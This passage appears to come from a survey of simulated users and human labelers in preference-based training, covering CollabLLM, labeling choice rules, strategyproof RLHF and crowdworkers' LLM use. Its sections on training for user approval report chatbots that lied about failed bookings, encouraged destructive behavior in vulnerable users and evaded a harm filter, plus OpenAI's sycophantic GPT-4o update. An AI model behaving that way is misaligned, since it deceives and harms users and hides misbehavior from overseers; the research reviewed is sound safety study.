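The test provides little evidence about the best current simulators, because Wang and Hu tested no frontier models, and the largest model they used was Qwen 2.5 72B. They also had to guess which wording went with each question in the original study. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a simulator by whether its choices look plausible, because the models correctly preferred confident answers but badly misjudged how strongly people prefer them.

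### Training an assistant with simulated users

A developer who trains on simulated conversations needs the resulting assistant to work with people, even if the simulated users aren't very realistic. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tested this with an assistant trained to ask useful questions. Training that rewards each reply separately tends to discourage questions, because a question doesn't finish the job. CollabLLM instead scores a reply by what happens afterwards. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for another couple of turns, several times over, and the average outcome becomes the reward. The score for each conversation is

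task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity,

where λ sets the penalty for long conversations and a model judge rates the interactivity.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way for writing documents, programming and mathematics. In simulated writing sessions, the most interactive version raised the interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100. Its documents were also more similar to the target articles, with BLEU rising from 32.2 to 36.8. Prompting the original model to ask questions gave an interactivity score of 62 and a BLEU of 35.0.

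Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowdworkers each write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. Satisfaction rose by 17.6% with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. They found CollabLLM "highly engaging" in 63.8% of cases, against 42.6% for the original. The improvement carried over to people for writing, but the study did not test the programming or mathematics assistants on people.

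The human test may have favored CollabLLM, however, because the crowdworkers and its simulated user had similar instructions. The simulated user was told to start with vague requests and reveal details later. The crowdworkers were told not to paste in all their notes at once, to answer the assistant's questions and to continue for at least eight exchanges. Ordinary users can give all the details in their first message, or ignore a question they find tedious. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The simulated user had also been given the finished article it was supposed to ask for, while the crowdworkers began with only a rough idea. This difference makes the successful transfer more impressive, but an assistant can't learn much about helping people who change their minds if its simulated user already has a finished target.

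*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen 2.5 3B, with the same reward and training algorithm. One simulator was a model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat. In a test with 283 people, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people detected no benefit from the training. The assistant trained with the more realistic, WildChat-trained simulator won 58.1%.

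On a benchmark of real users' requests scored by model judges, assistants trained with role-playing simulators won 55% to 61% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, depending on the simulator's prompt. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 68%. The model judges ranked the two approaches correctly but showed a gain from role-playing that people did not confirm. A larger role-playing model didn't clearly help, while a larger simulator trained on real messages did.

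Suh and colleagues think the role-playing simulator was too predictable and that the assistant therefore learned to handle only a narrow range of conversations. But CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and its gains carried over to real people. The studies differ in their rewards, models and tasks, and the instructions to CollabLLM's participants may have made them behave more like its simulator.

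Training on real messages doesn't make a simulator better for every purpose. UserLM-8B, which was trained on WildChat in much the same way, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, lower than most general-purpose models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator that produces varied requests for training can still be bad at following the detailed instructions of a τ-bench task.

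### Training for simulated approval

CollabLLM's reward included a measure of task success, but developers can also train directly on whether users approve, for example with a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users approve of replies that harm them. They started with safety-trained chatbots, mainly Llama 3 8B. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another model supplied the users' approval or disapproval, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

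The four settings were therapy-like conversations, booking travel, advice on risky choices, and politics. In the booking setting, the reservation system failed but the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage destructive behavior in users who wanted encouragement. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

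In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Because giving it to everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, the chatbot learned to recognize the vulnerable users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

Safeguards had mixed results. Ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training.

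Because no people took part in the experiment, it doesn't show how many real users would approve of such replies, whether a chatbot could identify those users from ordinary conversations, or whether they would follow its advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that this matters less than it seems because a small minority of exploitable users is enough for the problem to arise. They also say that a direct test would be expensive and might be unethical, and point to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made people more likely to approve wrong answers.

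The argument about minorities is strong, but it doesn't account for how easy the minority was to identify. A language model wrote the vulnerable users' descriptions from a prompt that asked for signs of gullibility or dependence. The researchers report that the exact descriptions didn't matter, but simulated people tend to resemble each other, and real vulnerable users may share no obvious pattern. Wen and colleagues' study doesn't settle this, because it tested whether people could be misled about correctness and had no vulnerable group for the model to target. The simulated-user experiment is convincing evidence that a model trained for user approval will learn to identify and exploit a group like this if the group exists and is recognizable.

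### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says training had included a new reward signal based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

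The GPT-4o case supports the basic concern behind Williams and colleagues' experiment. Real users' approval was part of the reward, and the model became more eager to please in ways that could harm them. Safety checks also failed in both cases. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, a weakness that Williams and colleagues had listed among the reasons user ratings can be exploitable.

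The parallel is loose in other respects. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Its account describes general sycophancy and gives no evidence that the model had learned to lie about its actions or single out vulnerable users. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

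The update had also passed a test with a small number of real users before release, and their ratings and behavior suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response. More realistic simulated users would probably have liked it too. Catching the problem would have required someone to judge whether the replies were good for the users, not just whether the users liked them.

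## How people turn opinions into labels: choice rules, shortcuts and misreporting

Two people who want the same thing from an AI system can still label the same pair of clips differently. One may judge by the points scored and the other by how well the agent played. A simulated annotator turns preferences into labels with a fixed rule, which usually assumes that people compare total reward and make random errors. Real labelers don't follow that rule closely. Their labels also depend on the wording of the question, the design of the screen, and whether they have a reason to lie or save effort.

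### Total reward and regret

The scripted labelers in B-Pref and most other control experiments use the total-reward rule, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with each clip's total reward, R₁ or R₂, as its score:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Let V(s) be the reward that a perfect player could still collect from situation s. The regret of a clip is

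regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)],

and the regret rule is

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁))).

Perfect play has zero regret, and every mistake adds regret. For tasks that involve chance, a fuller version of the formula scores each decision by its average result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move and earns 50 for reaching its destination, which is six moves away. In clip A, the van drives two moves towards the destination. In clip B, it drives two moves away but picks up a coin worth 1 point.

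| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −2 | −1 |
| Value at the start | 44 | 44 |
| Value at the end | 46 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

A labeler who follows the total-reward rule picks B 73% of the time, while one who follows the regret rule picks A 95% of the time.

Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers the rules and payoffs of a similar delivery game, then collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. They scored each rule by its average log loss, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. The regret rule scored 0.57 and the total-reward rule 0.62, which means they gave the workers' actual choices typical probabilities of about 57% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither rule predicted individual choices well. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because workers could also answer "same" and neither formula allows for ties.

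The regret rule was also better for training with few labels. With about 20 to 90 labels, it led to near-perfect driving more often than the total-reward rule, and with 180 or more, both rules always led to near-perfect driving. The total-reward rule had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels purely to help it. With the first batch alone, the total-reward rule produced agents that did worse than random driving.

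Even perfect total-reward labels can leave out information the agent needs. If two clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so no label changes. But if each move earned 1 instead of costing 1, the best plan would be to drive around forever and never deliver anything. Regret labels would change, because driving around would no longer be a mistake. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random maps, using each rule both to generate the labels and to interpret them, and the regret rule did better with every amount of data. A script that compares total reward may therefore underestimate how much an agent can learn from people's labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids the problem by having its simulated labelers compare complete runs instead of short clips.

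### What labelers know and expect

The regret rule assumes that labelers can recognize the best possible play, which is doubtful in a difficult task. *SP3O* (2026) raises this objection and proposes an intermediate rule, under which labelers need only a partial understanding of what could happen next.

People also react to how a clip looks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behavior, with each clip's total reward shown as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most still chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect.

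People's expectations of an agent also affect how they label its behavior. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog whose behavior the researchers had programmed in advance. Everyone saw the same mediocre performance in the last round. They tended to give it positive feedback if the dog had been bad before, and negative feedback if it had been mediocre or good. A scripted annotator would have given the same score in every case. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar effect on comparisons. Changing people's beliefs about what a self-driving car could do changed which clips of its driving they preferred. If labelers' expectations rise as an agent improves, the same label may mean different things early and late in training.

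Some labelers may have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent labels leaned in particular directions instead of varying at random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, because consistent annotators may hold different values.

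### Changing how people choose

If people don't follow the rule that an algorithm assumes, developers can change the algorithm or try to change the people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach. They taught all participants the same payoffs for the delivery game, then tested three ways of influencing how people used those payoffs to choose:

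- They displayed each clip's total reward or regret, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two and base their choices on it.
- They replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for total reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The table compares each group with a control group. The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, without a significance test.

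| Method | Target rule | People (test/control) | Labels closer to the rule? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Total reward | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Total reward | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Total reward | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
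| New question | Total reward | 9/9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers had a clear effect, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward and wouldn't need labels. Training is more practical, though regret training didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people in the new game already followed the regret rule more closely than trained people followed the total-reward rule.

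Training people to label by total reward brought their labels closer to that rule but made the learned reward worse. The researchers attribute this to information that total-reward labels leave out. Making people behave more like a standard simulated annotator can therefore worsen the learned reward, even when the algorithm assumes they behave that way.

Changing the question is the easiest method, and its effects are the least predictable. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither new question made labels fit its target rule significantly better. A question meant to make people consider where the van ended up instead made their choices fit the regret rule better.

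These were small experiments with simple games. For chatbots, the two rules usually coincide, because developers treat each answer as a single decision. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the rules differ again when models reason in many steps, since people judge an unfinished solution by where it seems to be heading.

### How much damage a wrong model of people can do

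No formula will describe people perfectly, so it matters whether a small error in the formula causes a small or a large error in the learned reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this for systems that learn from demonstrations, in which people perform the task themselves.

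The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. Even when the difference between the assumed person and the real one is arbitrarily small, the learned reward can be badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs a person who behaves exactly as assumed except at the precise actions that appear in the data. The difference is tiny overall, but the reward is learned only from actions where the assumption fails. A real person is unlikely to differ from the assumed one in this pattern.

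The encouraging result is that, under an extra assumption,

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL,

where KL is the average divergence between the real person's behavior and the assumed behavior, and c depends on how people's choices respond to changes in the reward. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the error. The assumption roughly excludes people who become less likely to choose an option as its reward rises, then more likely again. Hong and colleagues admit that even some simple navigation tasks violate it.

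The researchers simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too much about immediate rewards. The error in the learned reward grew gradually with the size of the bias. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's error shrank steadily as the researchers replaced the assumption of near-perfect play with the players' actual habits.

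This human check is partly simulated, because the "human" behavior came from a model trained to imitate the ten players. It also involved only one unknown number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues note that even a small error in the reward can lead to bad behavior in a new environment. Neither theorem covers comparisons between clips or answers, so the work is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

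*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that simulated people's irrational behavior did less damage than wrongly assuming that they made only random errors.

### A simulated test of a labeling interface

*DxHF* (2025) is a rare case where researchers simulated how labelers read and then tested the prediction on people. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split two long answers into short claims. It prints less relevant claims in lighter gray and draws links between similar claims across the answers.

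In the simulation, a language model scored the helpfulness of 50 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. One simulated labeler compared whole answers. The other three compared all the claims, only the relevant claims, or the relevant claims with extra weight for linked ones. The researchers drew each labeler's choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, with β between 0 and 10. All three claim-based strategies were more accurate than comparing whole answers when β was below 2, and the one with links was the most accurate throughout. The benefit leveled off above a β of about 3. The simulation predicted that the interface would help, especially when labelers were unsure (low β).

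In the human study, 160 people each judged five pairs with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. As predicted, the new interface improved accuracy, from 61.6% to 66.3% overall and by 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded people who were completely certain of their answers. However, people took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison, and some found the extra information distracting on simple questions. The simulation couldn't have predicted either drawback because its labelers had no limits on time or attention.

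The agreement between the simulation and the human study about uncertainty is weaker than it seems, because β determined how randomly a simulated labeler chose, while people in the human study reported how confident they felt. The researchers also didn't test whether the benefit differed between confident and less confident people.

The simulated benefit could even come from adding scores instead of averaging them. The paper describes an answer's score as the average of its claims' scores, but its formulas add them up. Suppose one answer deserves 0.7, the other deserves 0.6, and β is 2. A labeler comparing the whole answers picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer consists of ten claims with those same scores, the sums are 7 and 6, and the labeler picks the better answer 88% of the time. Adding up the scores has the same effect as raising β, so it would help most at low β even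 if claims were no easier to judge than whole answers. If the simulation did use sums, it may have made the right prediction because of the summing, not because claims are easier to judge.

The human study measured accuracy as agreement with the dataset's original human labels, and it used only ten pairs of answers. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. This ranking matches the simulation's, but with 108 judgments per version, each figure has a standard error of more than four points. GPT-4 also writes the claims that people compare, so it partly shapes the labels collected this way.

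### How one labeler can gain by lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers labelers who, unlike those discussed so far, may misreport their opinions. They know that their answers will shape a system and want it to suit themselves. In one method the paper analyzes, the developer fits a separate reward to each person's labels, adds the rewards together and chooses the policy with the highest total.

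An example from their proofs works as follows with three labelers, using invented names for the features. A chatbot can have one of two styles:

| Feature | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.990 | 0 |
| Wit | 0 | 0.100 |
| Emoji | 0 | 0.995 |

Labeler 1 cares only about wit, and labelers 2 and 3 care only about clarity. Each gives their favorite feature a weight of 1, and the method allows weights of up to 2. If everyone is honest, style A has a total of 1.980 and style B has 0.100, so the developer chooses A, which has no value to labeler 1.

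Labeler 1 then pretends to care only about emoji, with a weight of 2, by very consistently picking whichever answer has more of them. Consistent choices imply a strong preference in the Bradley-Terry formula. Style B's total becomes 1.990, just above A's 1.980, so the developer chooses B and the chatbot fills its answers with emoji that nobody wanted. Labeler 1 gains 0.100, while the other two lose 0.990 each.

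The lie works only because labeler 1 knows roughly what the others will say and because the method adds up strengths of preference. But Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for a method that tries to make the least satisfied labeler as happy as possible. They also cite earlier work showing that standard training on pooled labels resembles the Borda count, a voting system that can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

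### The cost of preventing lies

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can do better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers (k ≥ 4), a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

The argument treats labelers as voters and possible policies as candidates. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that can elect three or more candidates and never rewards lying must always follow the same voter. Suppose there are five labelers and the method always follows the first. Labeler 1 values policy X at 1 and policy Y at just under 1. The other four value Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The method chooses X, for a total value of about 1, when Y would have given nearly 5. A method that only chooses between two fixed policies can avoid always following one labeler, but it does badly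 whenever everyone prefers a third policy. Choosing at random among these methods doesn't avoid the loss either.

This is a worst case, and real labelers' interests are rarely so opposed. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a compromise that uses the median of the labelers' weights for each feature, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. In the emoji example, the reported weights on emoji are 2, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect. The method guarantees that a labeler can gain only a little by lying, and that this gain shrinks as each labeler provides more labels. The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the policy can adjust every feature independently. Using the median also discards minority preferences, so labeler 1's honest wish for wit would have no effect either.

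### Do real labelers lie?

There is little evidence that real labelers lie to steer a system. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no human data. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Treiman and colleagues, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite. People often changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it desirable norms. These people were misreporting, but a developer might welcome the changed answers.

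Better evidence of strategic behavior comes from outside labeling. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which an app paid participants if it classified them as high earners. When participants could see the app's formula, they tended to change their behavior in the right direction, though with wide variation. When they couldn't, they often changed it in the wrong direction. Labelers usually know even less about how a developer will use their answers, so most would probably struggle to manipulate the result. An organized group with a strong interest in the outcome might do better.

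Lies in existing data are also hard to detect. For example, some of eBay's unreliable star ratings may have been deliberately inaccurate, but we can't tell from the ratings alone why people gave them.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

Paid labelers have a more obvious incentive to finish quickly than to gain influence. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text.

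More recent figures vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two sites and flagged 83.7% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk for using language models, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Both samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

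Researchers may not notice when crowdworkers submit answers written by a language model. In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing such answers. Most of the 44 recognized them by their writing style. Only five had used automated detectors, and no detector is reliable in all cases.

All these figures concern written answers, so they don't show how many preference labels come from language models. Workers may be less tempted to automate a choice between two chatbot answers because it takes only a click. But a language model could save them from reading two long answers, and a click has no writing style that could reveal they used one.

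Labels that workers copy from a language model would make simulated annotators look more human than they are. Suppose people working unaided agree with a model judge on 65% of pairs, but 30% of the "human" labels come from a language model that agrees with the judge on 85%. Measured agreement would then be 71% (0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 85). Collecting more labels from the same workers wouldn't correct the figure.

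The risk that workers used a chatbot depends on when and where researchers collected their labels. Knox and colleagues published their study before the release of ChatGPT, so their workers are unlikely to have used one. AlpacaFarm's annotators worked on Mechanical Turk in 2023, the year Veselovsky and colleagues made their estimate. A worker who copied a good model's answers might have passed the project's screening test. Recording keystrokes wouldn't reliably detect chatbot use in a task done by clicking, so researchers may have to watch people work if they need to be sure that the labels are their own.
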